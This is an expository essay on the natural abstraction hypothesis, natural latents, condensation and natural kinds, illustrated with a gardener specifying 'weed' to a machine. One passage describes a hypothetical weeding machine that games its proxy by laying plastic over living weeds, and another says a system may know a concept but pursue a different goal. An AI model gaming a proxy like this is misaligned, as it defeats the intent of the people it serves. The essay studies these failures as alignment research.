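# Why human concepts can be hard to specify even when the world's structure makes them useful

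## The world's structure and the concepts people build on it

Concepts, such as *tree*, *gear*, *fish* and *weed*, are the units of thought people use to sort things into kinds, draw inferences and decide what to do. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main answers: a mental representation, an ability (such as telling cats from other things), or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. Cognitive scientists mostly use the first, which also suits a comparison between minds, because two minds can make the same judgments while representing the matter differently.

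A small child can learn *apple* from an example or two, without a definition. This is hard to explain on the classical theory of concepts, which psychologists and philosophers have doubted for decades. In that theory, a concept is a definition built from simpler concepts, as *bachelor* is defined as an unmarried man. If every concept worked like that, we could pass one on to a stranger or a machine just by writing out the definition. For a word like *apple*, something other than a definition must narrow down what the word could mean, and one candidate is the structure of the world.

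### What an abstraction keeps

A metal gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but someone who wants to predict how the rest of the gearbox will move needs only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. An abstraction is a summary that, like this angle, drops most of the detail about some part of the world and keeps what matters at a distance, whether in space, in time, or in steps of cause and effect.

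In symbols, let *X* be the full state of the gear, *Y* anything far away from it, and *f(X)* the summary. The summary is a good one when

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f(X)*),

which means that somebody who knows only the angle predicts *Y* as well as somebody who knows the position of every atom. The equation has to hold for distant things in general, since a summary that served for a single *Y* would be a trick for one question. In practice it holds approximately, and it can break. Once a tooth snaps off, the angle is no longer enough.

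John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want), gave a more everyday example in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, around 6 × 10²³, yet six numbers are enough to specify its position and orientation. Filan objected that one also needs to know whether the lid is open, and Wentworth granted that this could take up to six more numbers.

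Most of the detail doesn't matter, mainly because noise and chaos destroy it. When billiard balls collide, any small error in our knowledge of their paths roughly doubles. After 26 doublings, an error of one nanometre grows to almost seven centimetres, which is more than the width of a ball, and the original measurement is useless for working out where the balls are. But if the balls bounce without loss, their total energy stays the same however long they roll, so it remains worth knowing. Information that survives in this way is what a distant observer can use.

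It is also mostly what people care about. Wentworth gives the examples of his trousers, windows and trees, rather than fluctuations in quantum fields. People express their wishes in terms of such things, so a machine has to pick out the same things to carry those wishes out.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that the world supplies these summaries and that minds find them. It contains three claims, which can be true or false separately.

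- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and speech.
- Convergence: many different kinds of mind come to use approximately the same summaries.

Abstractability is the safest of these claims. Engineers design working circuits using voltages and currents, without tracking individual electrons. Convergence is harder to assess, partly because "many different kinds of mind" is vague. When Filan asked Wentworth which minds he meant, Wentworth answered that his mathematics did not yet address the question. A sensible version of convergence allows for minds that could learn a summary but don't yet use it. For example, a person from a snowless island has no concept of snow but would pick it up within minutes of a first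 snowfall.

The interview's best argument for human-compatibility concerns infants. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images a million bits long (Wentworth speaks loosely of a megabyte), and so 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of dividing them into apples and everything else. A learner that considered every division equally likely would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to settle on one. Babies need only one or two, so Wentworth concludes that they must already have some notion of what sort of thing a word might name. Natural abstractions would explain what that notion is.

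The argument is convincing that the options are narrow, but weaker on why. The infant has the same kind of brain as the adult who says "apple", and a quirk shared by all human brains would let them understand each other just as well as a real division in the world would. If the quirk is the explanation, a mind without it might not understand what the adult means.

Abstractability can hold where human-compatibility fails. In a large simulated network with random wiring, where each variable depends noisily on a few neighbours, distant regions may share only a few dimensions of information. Those dimensions make a good low-dimensional summary, but no human language has a word for any of them. The reverse case, a concept that no summary of the world quite matches, is the one that causes trouble for anyone giving instructions.

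Wentworth told AXRP that the hypothesis allows for some human concepts missing the natural boundaries some of the time, and that people would get badly confused whenever they used such a word with one another. Filan suggested the whale as an example, since some biblical texts seem to count it as a fish. Wentworth did not accept it as a miss. On his view, a word like *fish* refers to a cluster of similar things, which can have a well-defined centre and well-defined ways of varying without having a sharp edge. Whales sit at the edge of the fish cluster and also belong to the mammal cluster. Thinking of them as fish is more useful for studying their body shape, while thinking of them as mammals is more useful for studying their metabolism or genomes, which is most of what biologists do.

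That is a reasonable defence of the clusters, but it means accepting that they do not provide the yes or no that people want when they argue over whether a whale *is* a fish. That answer depends on the purpose of the person asking.

### A species and a weed

A garden shows the same thing more plainly. Whether a plant is a dandelion is mostly the world's doing. Dandelions have a common ancestry, so their leaves, flowers, roots and chemistry go together, and anyone who recognises the leaf can predict the seed head. A visitor with no interest in gardening would still find the category useful. (Only mostly the world's doing, since plants hybridise and botanists have to choose where to draw some of the lines.)

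Whether a dandelion is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. It is usually a weed in a lawn, but it is a crop in a bed where somebody grows dandelions for salad. The two plants may be genetically identical, and no measurement of the plants alone will show which one is the weed.

The concept *weed* partly reflects the structure of the world. Plants that gardeners call weeds tend to grow fast, seed freely and tolerate poor soil. Someone who studied only plants could easily arrive at a category like "fast-spreading plant that nobody sowed", which would match the gardener's judgment in most gardens on most days. Someone who also studied gardeners would do better, because *weed* is an excellent predictor of what ends up on the compost heap. An outsider can therefore learn the concept, but has to learn part of it from the gardener.

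The concepts people care about range between these two. A learner can get close to most of them by learning the world's regularities, but the part those regularities don't determine makes them hard to specify.

### One set of abstractions or several

How hard a human concept is to specify depends partly on which version of the hypothesis is true. On the strong version, there is a unique set of natural abstractions, and any capable mind that attends to a given part of the world ends up with it. On the weaker version, there is a small set of useful abstractions, and different minds use different ones. The whale example supports the weaker version, because *fish-shaped swimmer* and *descendant of the first mammals* are both good summaries.

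Wentworth expects the concepts a mind could have to be roughly discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but he thinks no natural concept differs only slightly from *tree*. For example, if points on a page form six clumps in two rows of three, one clustering method may find six groups, another three columns, and another two rows. The methods will disagree slightly about points near the edges, but one would not expect a smooth series of answers from six groups to two.

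The best reason for doubt comes from data compression. When a compressor must discard some relevant information, what it should keep depends on what its user cares about, so a slight change in what the user cares about may slightly change what it keeps. This dependence disappears if the compressor can keep everything relevant. A person can easily hold a gear in mind as one number, but a forest or a friendship has too much relevant detail for that, so a continuum of slightly different concepts seems quite possible for things of that sort.

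How much it takes to specify a concept depends on how many candidates there are. If each thing has one natural concept, a rough description is enough to identify it. If there are a thousand candidates, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out the right one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the candidates form a continuum, any finite list of questions leaves similar concepts that fit all the answers but differ from the right one elsewhere.

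### Terms for describing a mismatch

Suppose that the gardener buys a weeding machine. Leaf shape, colour and height are observables, quantities that the machine can measure directly. Species is a latent variable: it appears in a model to explain the observables, and the machine never measures it. A model with observables *x* and a latent variable *z* predicts by adding up the possibilities,

P(*x*) = Σ P(*z*) P(*x* | *z*),

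where the sum runs over the values of *z*, here the possible species. The things and variables in terms of which a model describes the world make up its ontology. The gardener's ontology has beds, crops and weeds in it. A botanist's has lineages, and the machine's may have neither.

The intended concept is what the gardener means by *weed*, including how she would judge new cases once informed about them. If she calls an unfamiliar seedling a weed but changes her mind after learning that it is a wildflower she has wanted for years, the intended concept matches her second judgment. A specification is whatever she gives the machine to identify that concept, such as a definition, a set of labelled photographs, a reward for each correct removal, or a pointer to a variable in the machine's own model.

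The formula shows why we can infer little about a model from its good forecasts. The left side is a distribution over observables alone, and many choices of *z* can produce the same distribution. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that have learned to make identical predictions about everything observable, but whose models may contain different latent variables. They give a condition under which one agent can be sure of expressing its latent variables in terms of the other's, and they call latent variables that meet this condition natural latents.

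### Where a mismatch can enter

Between the gardener's meaning and the machine's behaviour there are four places for things to go wrong.

1. The concept holds something that the world does not fix. *Weed* depends on the gardener's wishes, and a machine that has studied only plants lacks part of the concept however well it has studied them. Some concepts go further and depend on facts about the mind that uses them, as *easy to understand* does.

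2. Prediction does not fix the representation. Two machines can forecast next month's garden equally well while one of them tracks species and the other tracks some mixture of leaf shape and soil moisture. The gardener cannot tell which machine she has from the forecasts.

3. The specification does not pick the concept out. If every weed in her photographs happens to be growing on a gravel path, then "plant on gravel" fits the photographs as well as "weed" does. This can happen even when the machine already has the right concept somewhere in its model, because nothing in the photographs says which of the two she meant.

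4. A near match fails when something acts on it. Call a stand-in that has agreed with the intended concept so far a proxy, for instance "green showing between the rows". While the gardener pulls weeds by hand, less green does mean fewer weeds. A machine built to bring the green down to zero could lay black plastic between the rows and leave the roots alive underneath.

These faults need different repairs. More photographs may help when the specification is loose, but they won't help much if no photograph contains evidence of what the gardener wants. A proxy can also pass every recognition test, and its failure may appear only when the machine starts laying plastic.

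All four concern which concept a system has or has been given. The natural abstraction hypothesis does not address the separate question of whether the system is motivated by that concept. A neighbour with a grudge, for example, may know exactly which of the gardener's plants are weeds and use that knowledge to scatter the weeds' seeds. Even a proof that every capable mind learns the concept *weed* would not show what any of those minds would do about weeds.

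The distinction also matters when interpreting evidence. A machine that digs up the lettuces may lack the concept of a weed, or it may have the concept but a different goal. The ruined bed alone isn't enough to tell which.

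## When the world's structure fixes a concept

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent by two properties. If a forecaster's concept has both, the forecaster can be certain that any other good forecaster of the same things also has the concept, though perhaps in a different form. Without further assumptions about the other forecaster, this certainty requires both properties.

### Mediation and redundancy

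Their two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same pair of observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. These could be the views from two cameras, or the state of a pond in the morning and at night. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable *A*, and Bob's with a latent variable *B*. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, but they need not agree about anything else. Alice wants a guarantee that *A* is a function of *B*, so that anyone who knew the value of *B* could work out the value of *A*.

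A latent variable *L* mediates between the observables if they are independent given its value:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) P(*X*₂ | *L*).

In other words, *L* accounts for everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have to do with each other. It is redundant if either observable alone is enough to work it out, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

*L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A natural latent has both properties. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated chunks. Temperature is redundant because either chunk gives a very good estimate of it. Temperature also mediates, since once it is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of the other. Chaos has wiped out any finer connection between them.

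Variables with only one of the properties are easy to find. The complete state of the first chunk mediates, but nobody could recover it from the second chunk. Whether the gas is warmer than 20°C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because learning that the first chunk is at 80°C still gives more information about the second.

Even temperature meets the conditions only approximately, since two chunks of real gas give slightly different estimates of it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure how far a variable falls short in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip nobody has seen. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about *L* that remains after seeing one observable, written as the conditional entropy H(*L* | *X*₁) or H(*L* | *X*₂). The mediation error is the information *X*₁ still provides about *X*₂ once you know *L*, written I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *L*). Both errors are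 zero when a variable meets the conditions exactly.

### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

Everything else in the paper follows from the theorem that every mediator between two observables determines every redundant variable over the same two observables.

Anyone who knows *M* also knows *R*. Suppose instead that some value of *M* left *R* undecided between "hot" and "cold". Given that value, *X*₁ would sometimes read hot, and *X*₂ would sometimes read cold. Because *M* mediates, the two readings are independent given its value, so *X*₁ would sometimes read hot while *X*₂ read cold. But this is impossible, because *R* is redundant, which means that the readings always match.

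The approximate version has the same shape:

H(*R* | *M*) ≤ I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *M*) + H(*R* | *X*₁) + H(*R* | *X*₂).

The doubt about *R* that remains after learning *M* is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors, so small violations of the conditions leave little doubt about *R*.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest possible mediator. It also determines every other redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other. One may think in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, but they have the same concept. This is a case of identifiability, meaning that the data and the assumptions leave only one possible representation, up to relabelling.

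### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because Carol can compute it from the first batch and can nearly always guess it from the second. If she sees only the second batch, her average remaining uncertainty about that median is about 0.058 bits.

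We can check that figure with a quick calculation. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. The bias falls in that range about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

With no mediation error and a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, to at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound is loose because it counts the redundancy error twice. The first batch gives the median exactly, so the error only needs to be counted once, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

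The bias nearly determines the median, but not the reverse, since 510 heads and 950 heads have the same median and suggest very different coins. An agent with the concept of bias could easily understand the concept "mostly heads", but an agent with only that concept would be missing most of what the first agent knew.

### Translation between two agents

Alice's guarantee follows if *A* is a natural latent. Bob's latent *B* mediates, by assumption, and *A* is redundant, so *B* determines *A*. Because Alice and Bob agree on predictions, Alice's two ways of computing *A*, one from each observable, also match under Bob's probabilities. The only thing Alice needs to know about how Bob thinks is that his latent fully explains the connection between the two observables.

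Conversely, if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use, *A* has to be natural. This is because Bob might not do any abstracting. He could use *X*₁ itself, the whole recording from the first camera, as his latent. *X*₁ is trivially a mediator, because given *X*₁, no uncertainty is left in *X*₁ that could depend on *X*₂. So if *A* is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also have used *X*₂, so *A* must be a function of *X*₂ as well, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

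I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *A*) must still be zero, or nearly so, but the setup already requires this of both agents.

The converse shows only that Alice can't count on Bob to share her concepts that are not natural latents. Hardly any mind would use a raw camera recording as a concept, and if we knew that Bob had a limited memory, for example, he might share some of these concepts.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Bob's latent contains Alice's, but it may contain much else that Alice has no way to express. This is the more useful direction for the gardener, who wants the machine's model to contain her concept and doesn't mind if it contains others. Someone who wanted to understand everything in the machine's model would need a stronger guarantee.

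Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the result to check whether their concepts are likely to survive a change of theory. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and its latent variable for them is natural, then any new theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains the connection between those parts must contain the old variable somewhere. General relativity contains Newtonian gravity in roughly this way.

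They also offer reasons to expect natural latents in ordinary minds and machines. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, while one that must cope with losing an input should favour variables it can recover from the others. These arguments are plausible but informal. The theorem compares agents that already have their latents and does not cover how a learner acquires them.

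### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. For one to exist, *X*₁ and *X*₂ must share some quantity that each fixes exactly, and must be independent once that quantity is given. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this to two older measures from information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the most information that can be determined exactly from either observable alone. Wyner common information is the least information a variable must carry to make the observables independent once it is given. An exact natural latent can exist only when the two measures are equal, which they aren't for most distributions.

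A small amount of noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. If *X*₁ is a fair coin flip and *X*₂ is a perfect copy, the flip itself is a natural latent. If the copy is wrong 1% of the time, every combination of values is possible, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either variable alone. A constant doesn't explain why the two flips usually match, so no exact natural latent exists. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) accordingly calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects".

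This is less damaging than it sounds, because people would use the approximate theorem in practice. In the noisy example, *X*₁ still mediates exactly, and *X*₂ leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about *X*₁. But the approximation has to be good. If the best available latent has an error of half a bit on a one-bit concept, the theorem is nearly useless, even though it still applies.

The quality of the approximation can depend on how the observables are grouped. With 1,000 rolls of a biased die, one roll tells you little about the bias, so treating each roll as a separate observable gives poor results. Splitting the rolls into two groups of 500 gives much better results, because either group yields nearly the same estimate. Grouping also works for a gas, but it is less clear how to apply it to a dog. One cannot tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, and a patch of flesh large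 enough to identify the animal may have to include some DNA. Requiring only that the dog be identifiable with any one atom missing is too weak, since a dog remains recognisable after much larger losses. The right condition is presumably somewhere in between, and finding it is an open problem.

Some natural latents don't correspond to anything people would call a concept. If Bob copies a scribble from one of Alice's drawings into one of his own, the scribble is a natural latent over the two drawings. But a concept for the scribble is worth having only if it turns up elsewhere or predicts something else.

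Once Alice and Bob have found parts of the world with natural latents, they can use words for those latents and know that a translation exists. To have a conversation, they still have to work out which word refers to which latent, over which parts of the world. A machine could have an exact counterpart of the gardener's concept *dandelion* and still take the word to mean some other variable in its model.

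### When the predictions only nearly agree

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which no two real agents do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), which came out of the natural latents project, shows by counterexample that nearly identical predictions do not always lead to nearly identical natural latents.

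Suppose a communication channel takes in a million random bits, *X*₁, and outputs a million bits, *X*₂. If the channel works, the output equals the input. If it is broken, the output is random and independent of the input. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and assigns a probability of 1/2⁵⁰ to its being broken. Bob assigns that same probability to its working.

For Alice, the message *X*₁ is very nearly a natural latent, since the output almost certainly reveals it. For Bob, a constant serves as the natural latent, since there is almost certainly no connection to explain. The errors are around a billionth of a bit in both cases, but Alice's latent holds a million bits of information about the observables and Bob's holds none.

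The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual way to compare two probability distributions, measures the expected amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other. Here it is about 50 bits in either direction. Making the message longer and the small probability smaller can make the gap between the latents exponentially large compared with the divergence, so no general rule can bound the gap in terms of the divergence.

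How much this matters depends on whether 50 bits is a small disagreement. It is small compared with a million, but it means Alice and Bob each consider the other's view about as likely as guessing 50 coin flips in a row. It seems right for people who disagree that strongly about how something works to use different concepts for it. In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one reader compared them to neuroscientists with rival theories, who might reorganise their whole picture of the brain after a single short paper. The disagreement would also vanish once Alice and Bob watched the channel carry one message, because a million matching bits would outweigh odds of 2⁵⁰. The example is therefore more worrying for things neither agent has observed yet than for things both have seen many times.

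One partial repair is to construct the latent by drawing a fresh value for each observable given the values of the others, which is possible for any distribution. In Bob's case, this gives a variable that is usually random noise but has a tiny chance of containing the real message. It still differs from Alice's version by about a million bits, but the two versions now lead to conclusions about the observables that differ by only about 100 bits on average. A July 2024 addition to the essay gives a general bound for latents of this kind. The bound gets worse as the number of variables increases, and the essay describes it as mediocre.

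*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) shows that if a latent stays natural for a mixture of models however the weights change, it is approximately natural for every model in the mixture. Suppose a firm forecasts share prices with a weighted average of several models, and "market conditions" is a natural latent for the average. If one of the models is a random number generator, the latent will fail this test once that model gets enough weight. The test gives a way to recognise a latent that several models share, but it doesn't remove the counterexample.

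As of September 2025, the gap was still open. In the discussion of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their results when the agreement condition holds only approximately, though a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs partly avoids this problem.

### Objections to the mathematical programme

The 2025 theorem followed several years of work on natural abstractions, and some objections to that work also apply to the theorem. The most serious is that whether something is redundant depends on the choice of variables. Suppose that two particles sit on a line, and either both are to the left of some point or both are to the right. You can work out the side from either particle's position, so the side is redundant. Physicists also describe such particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. In that description, you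 can work out the side from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so the side is no longer redundant.

Wentworth replies that physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. Causes act locally, so a variable that mixed five distant patches of space would be an odd one to use. This argument rules out most strange choices, but it is less convincing against the centre of mass, which is an ordinary thing to calculate for a large number of particles. The theorem avoids the issue by assuming that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to split the observables. That assumption is reasonable for two cameras but much bigger for two minds with different senses.

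Another objection was that the early theorems only described what happens at infinity. The telephone theorem, for example, concerns a message passed down an endless chain. Information about the original can shrink but never grow at each step, so it must settle towards some limit, and whatever survives is passed on perfectly. But most abstractions people use don't last for ever. The speed of a gear matters to somebody standing next to the machine and makes no detectable difference in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism. Natural latents largely resolve the problem, since they apply to two finite chunks with a stated error. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced the new framework, they described the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing.

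The mathematics also doesn't establish the claim of abstractability, because the definition of a natural latent doesn't require it to be small. Alice's natural latent for the working channel was a million bits long. Wentworth has conceded that for a while he relied on intuitions from physics to treat the existence of a shared, conserved quantity as though it implied a low-dimensional one, and that this was too strong. Whether everyday summaries are small is an empirical question about our universe.

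When *B* determines *A*, someone with unlimited computing power could work out *A* from *B*, but doing so might be infeasible in practice. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. Information theory treats a message and its scrambled version as equivalent, but if the gardener's concept were present in the machine only in scrambled form, she couldn't use it. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed an account of how minds encode their abstractions, and for a time he worked mainly on that, but the 2025 theorem doesn't provide one.

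Finally, the programme had produced few experiments. Wentworth originally wanted the theory in order to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, but about two years after he announced the project there had been no major test, only some simple checks he had run on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. His defence was that it is easy to measure the wrong thing when the theory is unfinished, and that he cared more about getting to the right answer quickly than about having results he could defend to others. This defence has some merit, but the theorem still describes only ideal agents, and no proof can settle whether trained systems resemble them.

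### Condensation

A second theory, condensation, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Sam Eisenstat proposed it in 2025, and Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation* (2025), explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list. The clerk has a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little as possible.

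Suppose two questions each need 15 pages of material, and 10 of those pages are the same for both. The number of pages the clerk must fetch depends on how they are arranged.

| Arrangement | First question only | Second question only | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A complete notebook for each question | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A shared notebook and two private ones | 15 | 15 | 20 |

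The last arrangement is the best in every column. It puts the common material in one place, where it serves as a concept. This result depends on having visitors who ask several questions at once, because the clerk could otherwise just as well keep a separate, complete notebook for each question.

The first arrangement would be good enough for ordinary data compression, which minimises the total length of the file. One usually has to unpack a well-compressed file completely before using any of it. Condensation instead minimises the work needed to answer questions. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes the result as local relevance, meaning that answering a typical question takes only small pieces of the information.

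In the probabilistic version, the answers are random variables, which Eisenstat calls the givens, and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent contributes to some set of givens, and the latents that contribute to a given must together be enough to reconstruct it. The score for a set of questions *S* is

score(*S*) = Σ H(*L* | latents above *L*),

where the sum runs over the latents that contribute to at least one question in *S*, and the latents "above" *L* are those that contribute to everything *L* does and more. Conditioning on them reflects the fact that the clerk will always have the more general notebooks to hand when reading a more specific one.

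The score cannot be less than the joint entropy of the answers, which is the amount of information they contain. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions at once. This is demanding because, among other things, each given variable must by itself reveal every latent variable that contributes to it, much as either chunk of gas reveals the temperature.

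Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same givens are both close to perfect, they must approximately correspond. In the perfect case, any latent in Alice's system and all the latents above it together determine the matching set of latents in Bob's system, and vice versa. When each agent has a single natural latent, this reduces to the result that their latents are the same up to relabelling.

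Natural latents and condensation are closely related, and one can often be built from the other. For example, placing a natural latent over several observables at the top and giving each observable a private latent for its own details produces an approximate condensation. The main difference is that a natural latent is a single variable that captures what the observables share, while a condensation is a system of variables that also includes concepts that apply to only some of the observables and details specific to one. A mind with concepts of *animal*, *dog* and *this dog's limp* looks more like a condensation.

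Demski reports that Eisenstat also differs from Wentworth in outlook. Eisenstat thinks agents can share concepts without there being one correct way to represent the world. His mathematics, however, gives conditions under which there is a single correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

Condensation also has gaps. Some data cannot be condensed perfectly, or even approximately. The score counts the effort of fetching notebooks but not of thinking about their contents, so condensation has the same trouble with computation as natural latents. The rule that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag is also rather artificial. Demski would like to replace it, but points out that the obvious replacements remove the incentive to share material.

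*Research directions in condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes what happens under weaker conditions. If two systems are almost perfect and the latents in one are well separated, meaning that no two contribute to nearly the same set of givens, each of those latents corresponds to a distinct group of latents in the other system. If both systems have well-separated latents, the latents match one to one. Without separation, each latent in one system still depends on only a few latents in the other, but the latents need not pair up neatly.

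The survey illustrates this with a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly steps left or right at random. To summarise the walk, Alice might record the walker's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Bob does the same with slightly different cut points. Both summaries are sensible, because given the position at a cut, the path before it is independent of the path after it. But if Alice recorded the position at step 500 and Bob recorded it at step 480, none of her latents equals his, and she can only estimate his from a few of her own. Much of the world may be like this, including the shape of a tree, where the overall outline and the positions of the larger branches are not cleanly separate facts. Two agents could then understand each other well without having quite the same concepts.

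Both theories also start from a list of variables that someone has chosen. Demski suggests thinking of these starting points as questions of interest, since even dividing observations into variables involves some concepts. A gardener and a botanist with different questions about the same plants may therefore write different summaries, even if each condenses the observations perfectly.

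## What purposes, senses and customs add to a concept

A mind's goals, particular senses, limited memory and habits of speech can each change which concepts it forms, as can the questions it asks.

### Two agents on the same board

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when two minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. His main example is a game on a six-by-six board of pixels, each randomly black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, the agent receives a score and the board resets.

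Suppose an agent looks at a 36-pixel image and scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. One perfect program has a separate rule for each pixel. A much shorter program sorts the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half" and has one rule for each half. An agent with plenty of memory can use the long program and never form the two categories, but it needs them if training penalises long programs.

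A second agent could have the same view, controls and penalty, but be scored on white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. Harwood expects this agent to form the categories "rim" and "middle", and to have no use for halves.

These categories don't translate into the first agent's at all. The middle contains 16 of the board's 36 pixels and 8 of the 18 in the top half, the same proportion, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim.

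The game is a thought experiment, but it would be surprising if real agents behaved differently. Its starting colours are random, so no pixel's colour helps to predict another's, and there is nothing for a natural latent to capture. That is why the agents' goals determine the categories. By contrast, a dandelion's leaf predicts its seed head whatever anyone wants from the plant.

Harwood also gives examples that don't depend on a random board. If one system watches the world through a colour camera and another through a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the concept *blue*. A tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would not acquire the concept *Bulgaria*, because its brain is too small. Honeybees respond to a dance that indicates where the nectar is, while humans needed years of study to understand it, and only those who cared about bees made the effort.

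A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could set each of these cases aside by adding the condition that minds have similar senses, surroundings, limits or goals. Harwood worries that, with enough conditions, the hypothesis becomes the truism that identical minds form identical concepts.

### Wentworth's reply

In the discussion of Harwood's essay, Wentworth accepts only one of these conditions, that minds need roughly the same environment to converge. He thinks minds with different senses can converge too, although he expects that those with very different senses must be more capable first. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

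He also rejects the conditions about goals and limits. He would count it against the hypothesis if capable minds with different goals kept ending up with different concepts, provided that the goals rewarded general-purpose ability and the minds achieved it. The pixel agents don't qualify, since a couple of rules are enough for a perfect score. An agent that had to do many kinds of tasks in the same world would need nearly all of that world's natural abstractions, or at least the ability to pick them up when needed. A narrower agent would use only some of them, so on this view a bee and a mouse have different selections from one discrete set.

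Wentworth claims that a mind has to use the natural abstractions to reason both efficiently and correctly. It could skip abstraction and calculate everything from the particles up, but it might need exponentially more computing power or data. It could also use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, but then it would make mistakes.

This deals with the pixel game, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because whenever an agent fails to form some concept, a defender can answer that the agent wasn't general enough. The claim that concepts are discrete helps because it also applies to weak agents. Their concepts should be a selection from a list, with no continuous range of variants in between. Testing this would require someone to specify what is on the list.

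Alex Altair, who discussed the argument with Harwood, suggested a version that allows for more variation. In this version, small changes in an agent's goals would change its concepts only slightly, and only an exponentially different goal would change them a lot. This would be worth proving, but a proof would need a way to measure how similar two goals are and how similar two sets of concepts are, and Harwood had not found any work that provides one.

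A custom can build on a natural abstraction. Different societies have measured length in cubits, yards, stadia and metres. If history ran again, people would probably use other units, but we would still expect them to have the concept of distance and to agree that trees are taller than grass.

If both pixel agents play on the same board, each agent's goal becomes part of the other's environment. Each agent now has to predict what the other will do, so the agent that cares about halves has a reason to learn *rim* and *middle* as well.

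### Onions, garlic and lilies

Philosophers of science have a much older version of this dispute about natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect the structure of nature. John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, used the example of onions and garlic. Botanists traditionally placed both in the lily family, but cooks class them apart from lilies because onions and garlic have similar flavours and several of their relatives in the old lily family are poisonous. Botanists have since moved them to the amaryllis family, but this has not changed how cooks use them.

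Dupré calls his view promiscuous realism. He holds that many overlapping ways of classifying living things pick out real similarities, but that "there is no God-given, unique way to classify" the products of evolution (quoted in Robert Wilson's critical discussion of the view). On his view, the best way depends on both the organisms and the purpose of the classification.

Richard Boyd, by contrast, described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Dandelions share such a cluster because of their common ancestry. No single property has to be present in every member. This account depends more on causes in the world, and it excludes many groupings that people might find useful, such as the things on the top shelf.

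The two accounts overlap. The flavour of onions and garlic comes from sulphur compounds that form when something damages the plant's cells, so the cook's grouping has a mechanism behind it too. Boyd also accepted that the inferences a discipline needs to make partly determine which clusters count as kinds. The accounts differ on categories like *weed*. No mechanism in the plants unites all weeds, which belong together partly because gardeners want to remove them.

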